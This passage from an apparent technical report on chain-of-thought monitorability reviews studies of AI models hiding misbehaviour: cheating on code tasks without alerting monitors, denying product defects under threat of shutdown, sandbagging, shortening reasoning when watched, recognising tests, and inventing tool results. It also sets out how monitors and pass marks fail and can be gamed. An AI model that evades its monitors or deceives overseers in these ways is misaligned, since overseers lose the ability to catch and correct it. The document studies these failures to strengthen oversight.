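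A more ordinary difficulty is that developers sometimes reward models for short reasoning, because long reasoning costs money. Such a reward depends on the reasoning text, even if it only counts the words. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues applied one to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. After 200 training steps, a judge's rating of the reasoning on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. A developer might accept this modest loss for the savings, but someone should have to make that decision.

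### Training for monitorability directly

In a follow-up, Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding informative reasoning in a separate stage after ordinary training. This stage uses no monitor and no labels marking the model's behaviour as good or bad. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a summary also called *Monitorability Is Trainable*, say this avoids training against the monitor.

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. The stage tries to increase the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which is how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt already does. To estimate it, the training procedure samples n attempts at the same prompt. It then gives each attempt, with reasoning z and output o, the reward

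r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

Here |o| is the length of the output, and p is the probability the model assigns to that output after a given piece of reasoning. The formula compares the output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all n pieces of reasoning. For example, if there are four attempts and a single-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.275 and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the probability is the same after all four, the reward is zero because the reasoning doesn't help predict the output.

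Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the texts, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also limit how far the model can change the outputs it gives after a particular piece of reasoning. Without that limit, the model could earn reward by developing a private code in which innocent-looking phrases stood for particular outputs.

They tested the method on models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to cheat on programming tasks without alerting a monitor. Another model, a version of GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to hide product defects from customers after training on invented documents that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown.

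| Model | Misbehaviour | How often, before and after | Share the monitor caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cheats on programming tasks | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Denies a product defect | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

In 1,000 attempts by the Qwen model, the monitor would miss about 167 cheats, down from about 851. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent of honest attempts. Rewarding longer reasoning alone barely helped the monitor, which caught 3.9 per cent of cheats.

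Results were weaker for the model that had learned to keep its reasoning short. The new stage recovered 56 per cent of the lost rating on science questions like those used in training, while keeping 80 per cent of the savings in length. It recovered 42 per cent on a broader set of exam questions and 24 per cent on competition mathematics. The paper's abstract describes recovery across its three tests as "most or all", which overstates these results.

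The method also helped with an undamaged model, a small DeepSeek model that Anwar and colleagues trained on three sets of harmful requests. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the model's answer would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50, rose from 64 to 75 on one set and by about five points on each of the other two. But on one of those two, its combined score for misses and false alarms on unsafe answers worsened slightly, from 57.7 to 53.9.

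### A ban or a target

A developer could require the finished model to reach a target level of monitorability, or train the model towards that target. The requirement is compatible with a ban on scoring the reasoning, and would catch problems that the ban can't prevent. Training towards the target breaks the ban, because the reward in Anwar and colleagues' method depends on the reasoning text.

The case for training anyway is that developers can obey the ban and still get misleading reasoning, as happened with the flawed mathematics scorer. In Anwar and colleagues' earlier paper, adding an informativeness reward during ordinary training kept the monitor accurate on the mathematics and programming tasks, even when the model also earned reward for satisfying the monitor. The informativeness reward reduced but didn't eliminate cheating on the formal translation task.

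But informative reasoning doesn't necessarily help a monitor. If Y is the property the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats, then the earlier paper shows that

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The monitor needs I(Y; Z | X), the information about cheating, but training can instead raise I(O; Z | Y, X), the information about everything else in the output. For example, reasoning that listed all of a program's variable names without indicating whether it cheated would score well but would not help the monitor catch cheating.

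A model could also pursue the reward in ways the developer didn't intend. When Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of texts that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8 to 55.1 per cent. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the scoring in only about 1 per cent of cases, and the follow-up found that deleting copied answers hardly changed its monitorability results. The models tested are well behind the frontier, and nobody has shown that the gains survive further training or a more capable model's attempts at evasion.

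A more direct method is to reward a model when another model judges its reasoning to be monitorable. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) includes this method, using one fixed model as the judge in training and three others as monitors in the tests. Keeping the judge out of the tests is a sensible precaution, though one of the three monitors comes from the same Qwen family as the judge.

For a frontier run, the ban is the better starting rule. Engineers can check compliance during the run, and the ban keeps the text independent of the scores, but it also needs a tested minimum level of monitorability. Training for monitorability could then be a written exception, confined to a separate stage and judged by tests not used in the training.

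The developer should also keep a copy of the model from before that stage. In the programming experiment, most of the improvement came from the model switching to reasoning that led to correct programs, and only some came from it revealing the cheating that remained. Such a change could remove traces of a problem that the developer hasn't yet understood, so investigators should look for misbehaviour in the saved copy before relying on the new model.

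## Measuring monitorability and setting a pass mark

A minimum level of monitorability binds a developer only if someone can test for it and get a yes or a no. An acceptance test is a test, with its procedure and pass mark fixed in advance, used to decide whether a requirement has been met. The running example, a monitor that must flag 95 of 100 planted attempts to cheat, isn't yet an acceptance test because it doesn't specify which attempts the testers plant, which monitor they use, what the monitor may read, or how long the watched model thinks before acting. A developer who settles these points after seeing some results may well find a combination that passes.

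### Three kinds of evaluation

OpenAI published a large set of such tests in December 2025, with a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. The set has three kinds of evaluations, 13 in total, across 24 environments.

In an intervention evaluation, testers change one thing in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to an exam question. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. Process evaluations use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict a fact about the output that testers can establish independently, such as whether a program cheats.

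Some of the tests involve no misbehaviour, so they stay usable as models become better behaved, but OpenAI concedes that nobody knows how well they predict real failures. METR's early evaluations come closer to testing whether a monitor would catch a model hiding misbehaviour. METR gives an agent an ordinary task and a secret side task, then measures how often monitors catch the side task and how often agents carry it out undetected.

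### How OpenAI scores a monitor

A monitor could catch every cheat by flagging everything, so a score has to count false alarms too. OpenAI's metric is called g-mean². For process and outcome-property evaluations it is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. The product of the two is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for a monitor that flags everything, and at most 0.25 for one that flags at random.

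Intervention evaluations need a correction, because a model given a hint might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* sets out the full formula:

g-mean² = min(1, TPR/R) × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀), where R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, and p₀ is how often it does so without it. TNR₁ and TNR₀ are the true negative rates with and without the hint. R is the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint could have caused.

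Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 attempts with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. R is then 0.75, so the hint caused at least 60 of the 80 answers. The monitor reports the hint's influence in 48 of the 80, so its TPR is 0.6. The formula divides this by R, which gives 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. If both true negative rates are 0.9, the score is 0.72.

The correction is generous because it assumes that all 48 reports fall among the 60 answers that the hint caused. In the worst case, 20 of them fall among answers the model would have given anyway, which leaves 28 of 60, or 47 per cent, and a score of 0.42. *Learning to Be Monitored* includes a proof that the true detection rate lies between these two limits, and researchers led by OpenAI's Melody Guan derived equivalent limits in October 2026. With a pass mark of 0.6, the same data would pass at the upper limit and clearly fail at the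 lower one. A cautious developer would apply the pass mark to the lower limit.

### Main results and the monitorability tax

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor in 2025. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor, and stronger monitors caught more. But results varied between tests, and scores were very low on one designed to reveal reasoning about sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy).

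In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI noted that it had only two data points and that much larger runs might behave differently.

OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute to separate the effect of size from that of thinking time. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks and compared them at equal capability. A small model that thinks for a long time can match a large one that thinks briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor because it writes more of it down. A developer could therefore replace a large model on a low effort setting with a smaller one on a high setting. This would require more computation and slightly reduce capability, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax.

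The estimate of the tax is based on limited evidence. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, which were close to what the models had trained on, and the comparison did not account for how long customers would wait for an answer. Even so, the comparison shows that one model can pass at high effort and fail at low effort. An acceptance test should therefore cover the lowest effort setting that a customer or employee can select.

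A remedy that takes less compute is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning behind its reply. This improved detection, especially at low reasoning effort. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less, because models revealed more in their reasoning than in the reply itself.

### When a test has no result

Some tests can't produce a meaningful score, and a developer needs to decide beforehand how to treat them. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's work. During a large training run, the score on a test for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) seemed to fall, which made it look as though the model was learning to hide its reasoning.

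The model had mostly stopped sandbagging. The testers ran each problem 30 times with the instruction to underperform and 30 times without, and kept every problem on which the instruction seemed to have some effect. Even when an instruction has no effect, chance will make it seem to have one on many problems. The monitor was therefore marked as missing sandbagging on problems where the model hadn't sandbagged.

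Guan and colleagues now split the samples. They use 60 per cent to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, meaning one larger than 1.96 standard errors, and calculate the score from the other 40 per cent. Using the same samples for both steps would favour problems where chance had exaggerated the effect. If fewer than 10 per cent of problems qualify, OpenAI reports no score. The sandbagging test fell below that threshold from about step 600 of the run.

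A missing score shouldn't count as a pass. The model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may be behaving well only because it has recognised the test. The developer could rerun the test with a version of the model trained to misbehave, though that version may reason differently from the original.

### Control over the reasoning text

A monitorability score describes how a model reasons by default. To learn whether a model could hide its reasoning if it tried, OpenAI also measures how well the model can control its chain of thought (CoT controllability). Its March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* pairs ordinary benchmark problems with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. The controllability score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

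The 13 models tested scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent across more than 13,000 tasks. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

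Six months later, GPT-6 Astra looked very different. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's system card at length, reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra could also shorten its reasoning when it knew that a monitor was reading, and did so disproportionately when it was misbehaving.

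Writing in lowercase is very different from concealing a plan, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the link between control and lower monitorability as an open question. It also cites work in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised measured control, so a low score offers little assurance about a model that will be trained further.

### Can a developer forecast monitorability?

A developer choosing an architecture would like to know the result of the acceptance test before paying for the training run. OpenAI's November 2026 study comes closest to making this possible. It tracked two proxies, controllability and no-CoT capability (what a model can do without written reasoning), and linked each to specific design and training choices.

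| Influence | Proxy it can raise |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | No-CoT capability |
| Some architecture changes | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability |
| Training on model-generated text | Controllability |

OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. This conclusion is much more pessimistic than its 2025 results, but those results measured how much models revealed in tests, while the newer study used proxies for how much they could leave out.

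No-CoT capability is the easier of the two to forecast. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly correlates with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. A developer can estimate a planned model's perplexity from smaller runs, then estimate its no-CoT capability from the relationship between the two in earlier models. draganover wants every frontier laboratory to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has.

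The weakness is that a new model can depart from the trend. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that UK AISI's estimate for Astra before release was about 30 minutes. Its author would have expected five to nine minutes from the model's general capability. Earlier models could manage at most about six minutes, so at one doubling a year Astra made more than two years' progress at once. Part of that jump may be an error, because Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training. UK AISI also had little time for testing and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

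Controllability is harder to forecast because it is uncertain even whether reinforcement learning will raise or lower it. In March OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, and in November that reinforcement learning could increase it. Both findings may be true for different models and training tasks, but a developer planning a run needs to know which one applies to that run.

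OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning. One critic doubts this, because the drop was larger than expected from the trend and was concentrated in tests where a model would have something to hide. If OpenAI is right, developers could forecast the decline from capability but could hardly avoid it. Otherwise, the decline has another cause that developers might be able to find and remove, but forecasts from capability will be wrong.

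The proxies can justify caution before a run, such as more tests on saved copies. They can't replace the acceptance test, because nobody has established how a given rise in either proxy changes the share of sabotage a monitor catches.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or the reverse. A model's reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. If they are right, developers who show that a model's reasoning is faithful still need to test their monitors.

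In the first case study, an open model with 14 billion parameters analysed code for security flaws. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal numbers associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the model's stated reasoning was related to its answer.

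They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge whether each analysis was correct. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, yet it gave exactly the right label only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always choosing the most common label. Of 34 incorrect analyses from three models, the jury labelled only 4 as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted a claim about a memory error, though the claim was based on a misunderstanding of how the code measured text.

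The second case study had the opposite result. A monitor could detect when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. A simple rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning text may not have helped the monitor.

These studies are small, and judging whether a security analysis is correct is a different task from spotting sabotage. But every acceptance test should include the comparison with a simple rule. If a monitor that reads only actions catches 94 of 100 attempts and one that also reads the reasoning catches 95, the pass gives almost no information about the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* includes the gain from reading the reasoning, called uplift, among four indicators that it recommends developers disclose. An audit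 of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

Guan and colleagues argue that complete faithfulness is unnecessary. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the working. For a pass mark, it is enough to test whether the monitor gets the right answer.

### How many trials a pass mark needs

A monitor that catches 95 of 100 planted attempts may still have a true catch rate below 95 per cent. A monitor with a true rate of 90 per cent would catch at least 95 about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent would catch fewer than 95 in 38 per cent of tests. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 95 per cent requires at least 99 catches out of 100.

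That mark would often fail a good monitor, since one that truly catches 97 per cent of attempts would reach 99 only about one time in five. With 1,000 attempts, the mark drops to 96.2 per cent (962 caught), and the same monitor would pass more than nine times in ten.

The number of attempts needed grows quickly for lower miss rates. The formula for the chance that random samples miss a scoring fault applies here too. If the monitor catches all n attempts, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least 299. Every miss raises the number needed.

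| Misses in the test | Trials to show a miss rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a team writes ten sabotage scenarios and runs each 30 times. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction gives 300/(1 + 29 × 0.5), so the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as about 19 independent ones. Nineteen trials without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 15 per cent. Getting 300 independent trials would require writing 300 different scenarios, which is much more work than rerunning ten.

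The software engineers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why testing can't establish very low failure rates. They considered software for which regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If you know nothing else about a system, and it has run for some time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Other evidence, such as a good development process or the record of similar products, helps, but they found that it couldn't make up for that much missing testing.

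The same result holds for a monitor. If every miss rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first, then after n trials without a miss, the chance of another n without one is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over a half. A developer whose monitor has gone 299 trials without a miss should therefore be reluctant to rely on it to catch everything in the next 299.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a test at once. Showing a miss rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trials, which a frontier developer could perhaps run. But it has no way to write 3 million independent scenarios that resemble what a more capable model would attempt.

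### Rare misbehaviour and false alarms

A monitor that passes its test can still be impractical in use, because real misbehaviour is much rarer than the misbehaviour planted in tests. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 is bad and the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of honest ones. In a day with ten million transcripts, 100 would be bad and the monitor would flag about 10,000 honest ones. Even if it caught every bad transcript, there would be about 100 false alarms for each real case. At five minutes each, checking the false alarms would take more than 100 people a full working day. With the running example's limit of one false alarm per 100 honest transcripts, it would take ten times as many people.

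OpenAI's metric barely changes when a monitor raises far fewer false alarms. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of cases and raises false alarms on 1 per cent scores 0.941. Cutting the false alarms to 0.1 per cent raises the score only to 0.949, although staff then have nine-tenths fewer false alarms to investigate. A developer should therefore set separate pass marks for misses and false alarms, and base the false-alarm mark on the number of alarms its staff can investigate properly.

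A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it confirmed one in 100 false alarms, staff would face about 100 false alarms a day alongside up to 100 real cases. This assumes the two monitors make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both come from the same family of models.

### How a pass mark fails

Passing the test may be weak evidence of performance in real use if the planted attempts are unlike real ones. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and a monitor that is good at detecting one may be poor at detecting another. OpenAI acknowledges that each of its evaluations covers a single aspect of reasoning and that many properties remain untested.

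Averaging makes this worse because it can hide low scores in the tests that matter most. Astra's scores stayed almost perfect on some tests, and *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes the decline to tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. If a model scored 0.95 in 20 environments and 0.5 in the four that mattered most, its average would still be 0.875. Each dangerous kind of behaviour needs its own pass mark, so that a good result elsewhere can't offset a failure.

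The planted attempts may also be unrepresentative because the model can detect that they are planted. The sample-size calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. If it hides its reasoning only when the stakes are real, 299 successes provide no evidence about those cases, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

Tests in which a low score is the desired result are especially vulnerable to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A developer relying on written reasoning wants low no-CoT capability and low controllability, and a model can appear to have both by not trying. OpenAI concedes in its system card for Astra that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A surprisingly low score on either proxy should therefore prompt further checks, such as fine-tuning a copy of the model to do its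 best on the tasks. The full monitoring system did better than this admission might suggest. When asked to sabotage a task in tests, Astra mostly failed to get past close monitoring of its actions, and a monitor that read everything always detected hidden mathematics that needed written working.

Developers can also get a substandard monitor past the pass mark by trying repeatedly, without any help from the model. If engineers make ten slightly different monitors, each with a true catch rate of 90 per cent, the chance that at least one scores at least 95 out of 100 is about 45 per cent. This can happen without anyone cheating, if engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the monitor passes.

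Training on a metric can produce a misleading improvement. *Learning to Be Monitored* reports that after one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on a test with answer hints rose by 12.45 points when calculated with the generous upper limit, but fell by 6.22 points when calculated with the lower limit. A developer that published only the upper-limit result would have reported a clear success.

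Published tests can end up in the next model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks developers to publish standard evaluations, and OpenAI has released most of its own so that others can report comparable scores. To limit the risk, a developer could publish the method and some examples while a separate team keeps private the scenarios that decide whether the model passes. That team would log every attempt and replace any scenario whose details had reached the engineers.

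## Requirements that a model's workings be explainable

A monitor that reads the chain of thought becomes less useful as models do more without writing out their reasoning. A developer could therefore also ask for explanations that don't depend on that text. It could require internal signals that a simple detector can read, a model built from parts that people understand, or a tool or habit that produces explanations in words. These options increase computing by anywhere from almost nothing to a thousandfold.

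### Signals that a simple detector can read

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for detecting information in activations. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total might mean that the model is making a mistake or that it is lying, depending on the examples engineers used to fit the weights. Probes take little compute to run, but they can detect only information that the trained model stores in a simple form.

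Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of one such signal survives training. A probe ranked tokens by how badly the model predicted them. A model's confidence in its top choice already indicates much of this, so Carmichael counted only what the probe added beyond that confidence and the overall size of the activations. This measure, called observability, is a rank correlation, and 0 means the probe adds nothing. Controlling for both factors lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289 in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and removed about 60 per cent of the apparent signal on average across 14 models.

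The best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models that share their training data and most of their training recipe. Six of the eight sizes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. The other two, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, scored about 0.10, as did a second version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on slightly different data. All three had 24 layers, with 16 attention heads per layer. More complex probes didn't recover the signal, nor did looking in other layers.

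The signal had been there early in training, as Carmichael found by testing saved copies of two models:

| | Pythia 1B (16 layers, 8 heads) | Pythia 1.4B (24 layers, 16 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Observability at step 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Observability around step 16,000 | below 0.15 | below 0.15 |
| Observability at the end (step 143,000) | 0.246 | 0.106 |
| Perplexity at the end | 20.6 | 18.4 |

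The signal faded in both models even as they kept getting better at predicting text. It came back in the smaller model but not in the larger one, and the developer could not have noticed this from the perplexity figures.

The paper's title overstates the role of architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet they score 0.313 and 0.093, so the training recipe matters too. Within Pythia, the effects of layers and heads can't be separated, because the only sizes with 24 layers or 16 heads, the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models, have both. A developer therefore can't choose a safe architecture from a list, but could train a narrower model with the planned layers, heads and recipe. A trial of the 410-million-parameter Pythia would have given the right warning about the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but only if it ran long enough,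 because after 1,000 steps the larger model's signal was stronger than at the start.

A developer could require a probe of fixed design to reach a corrected correlation of at least 0.2 on the finished model, and have engineers investigate any saved copy that scores below 0.15. Halting the run at the first low score would be a mistake, since the healthy Pythia model's score also dipped. It would also be a mistake to rely on a single check midway through training, because the other model recovered briefly around step 64,000 before losing the signal permanently.

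The probe is inexpensive because it has only 2,049 fitted numbers for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The main expense is giving up a design or a half-finished run because of the result. A developer could also train the model to keep the signal readable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes this approach with explanations of activations, and measures the loss in performance as the increase in prediction error over a control model.

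A developer could technically meet this requirement by reporting the uncorrected correlation, or by choosing a property that is easy to detect but has little to do with safety. Carmichael's signal is about bad predictions, so a model could score well on it even if a probe couldn't detect sabotage. Even for the right property, a probe shows only that the information is present in the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may not be using it.

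### Models built to be understood

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each part connects to only a few others, so a person can trace what it does.

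The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they deleted parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects the opening mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

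Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure that nobody has yet seen is a much harder test of an explanation than asking whether it sounds plausible.

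The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues say they are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still describes that scale as a challenge. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers says having to train a new model is a downside, but one they tolerate because it makes the circuits so clean.

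Later papers disagree about how far to trust the circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the models compute. No developer could build a frontier model this way, so a requirement would have to be narrower. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a single important topic, such as deception, and using it as evidence in a safety case.

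Concept layers are far cheaper but explain less. The largest example in the recent work is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, which Madsen and colleagues described in their August 2026 paper. They first built a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 named concepts. Near its output, the model has to express its internal state as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts that it learned for itself, and a remainder. The score of any possible next token then splits exactly:

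token score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

On benchmarks, Steerling scores on average within about 10 per cent of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. They report that the layer reduces performance only slightly and that the loss doesn't grow with scale. These results are encouraging, but Steerling is a small model, and nobody has tried the approach on a frontier one.

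Madsen and colleagues also define what counts as interpretable, in terms specific enough to use as requirements:

- The concepts take part in the computation that produces the output.
- Their stated contributions predict what happens when someone changes them.
- Those changes resemble conditions the model met in training.
- The labels accurately describe what the concepts represent.
- The concepts account for at least a stated share of each prediction.

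A developer could easily satisfy the wording of the last condition without making its model more explainable. Steerling's concepts account for 87.6 per cent of its token scores, but this figure includes about 100,000 unnamed concepts. Suppose that named concepts contribute 1 point to a score, unnamed concepts 7, and the remainder 1.2. Concepts would then account for 87 per cent of the score, but named concepts for only 11 per cent. Deleting the remainder would raise the first figure to 100 per cent without explaining anything more. Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model performed much worse without it. A better requirement would be that named concepts alone account for at least half of the total, and that independent graders find their labels accurate.

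The labels can mislead too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a component can predict its concept well while also carrying other information. A component labelled "sports" might also encode a person's gender. The sum also explains only the final step. It can show that the concept of medicine made a word more likely, but not how the layers below activated that concept, and any planning would happen in those layers. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes text classifiers with concept layers at several depths, which could reveal more of the process. But these models learn their own concepts, so someone has to work out what each one means.

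An engineer can check before training that the design includes a concept layer and that the labels exist. The share can only be measured on a trained model, though it can be forecast from small models. For Steerling, one forecasting method gave 91.5 per cent and another gave 84.4 per cent. If the pass mark had been 90 per cent, the first method would have predicted a pass, but the finished model would have failed.

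Small trials also failed to reveal a problem that appeared in the last third of the main run, when the named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information. In a late copy of the model, some less common concepts never activated, however strongly the engineers pushed them. Training had never included this kind of push, so the test broke the condition that changes resemble those seen in training. The team added another training stage of 150 billion tokens to address these and other weaknesses, so a developer adopting such a requirement should plan for repairs.

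### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate a model's activations into English without changing the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the original activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

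This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read each text. Without this step, some runs had produced garbled text. The researchers later paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French to check whether they hid information in a private code. Reconstructions from the altered descriptions were only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning.

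The tool has led to at least one discovery that the researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that Russian was the user's real language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

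Claims about what a model believes are harder to test, because nobody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 suspected a test were more common when it was being tested. Such descriptions appeared in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed this suspicion in writing. Making the evaluations more realistic usually lowered the percentage. These results support using the tool to compare situations, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes anything.

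The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about a Korean dynasty, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. General themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate grew in other models and proposes a training signal that limits the growth.

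Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think the problem lies in the method itself. A description can be good enough to identify the right activations and still be wrong about what they do. A developer should therefore never accept a description on the basis of reconstruction quality alone.

A test with a known answer would be better. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a model a clerical task, such as checking the status of a licence, but breaks the tool it needs. Sometimes the model invents a result and doesn't admit it. A judge then checks the description for signs that the model knew the result was invented, such as the phrase "mock license records". A developer could require the descriptions to reveal at least 80 per cent of such inventions, with false alarms on no more than 5 per cent of honest answers.

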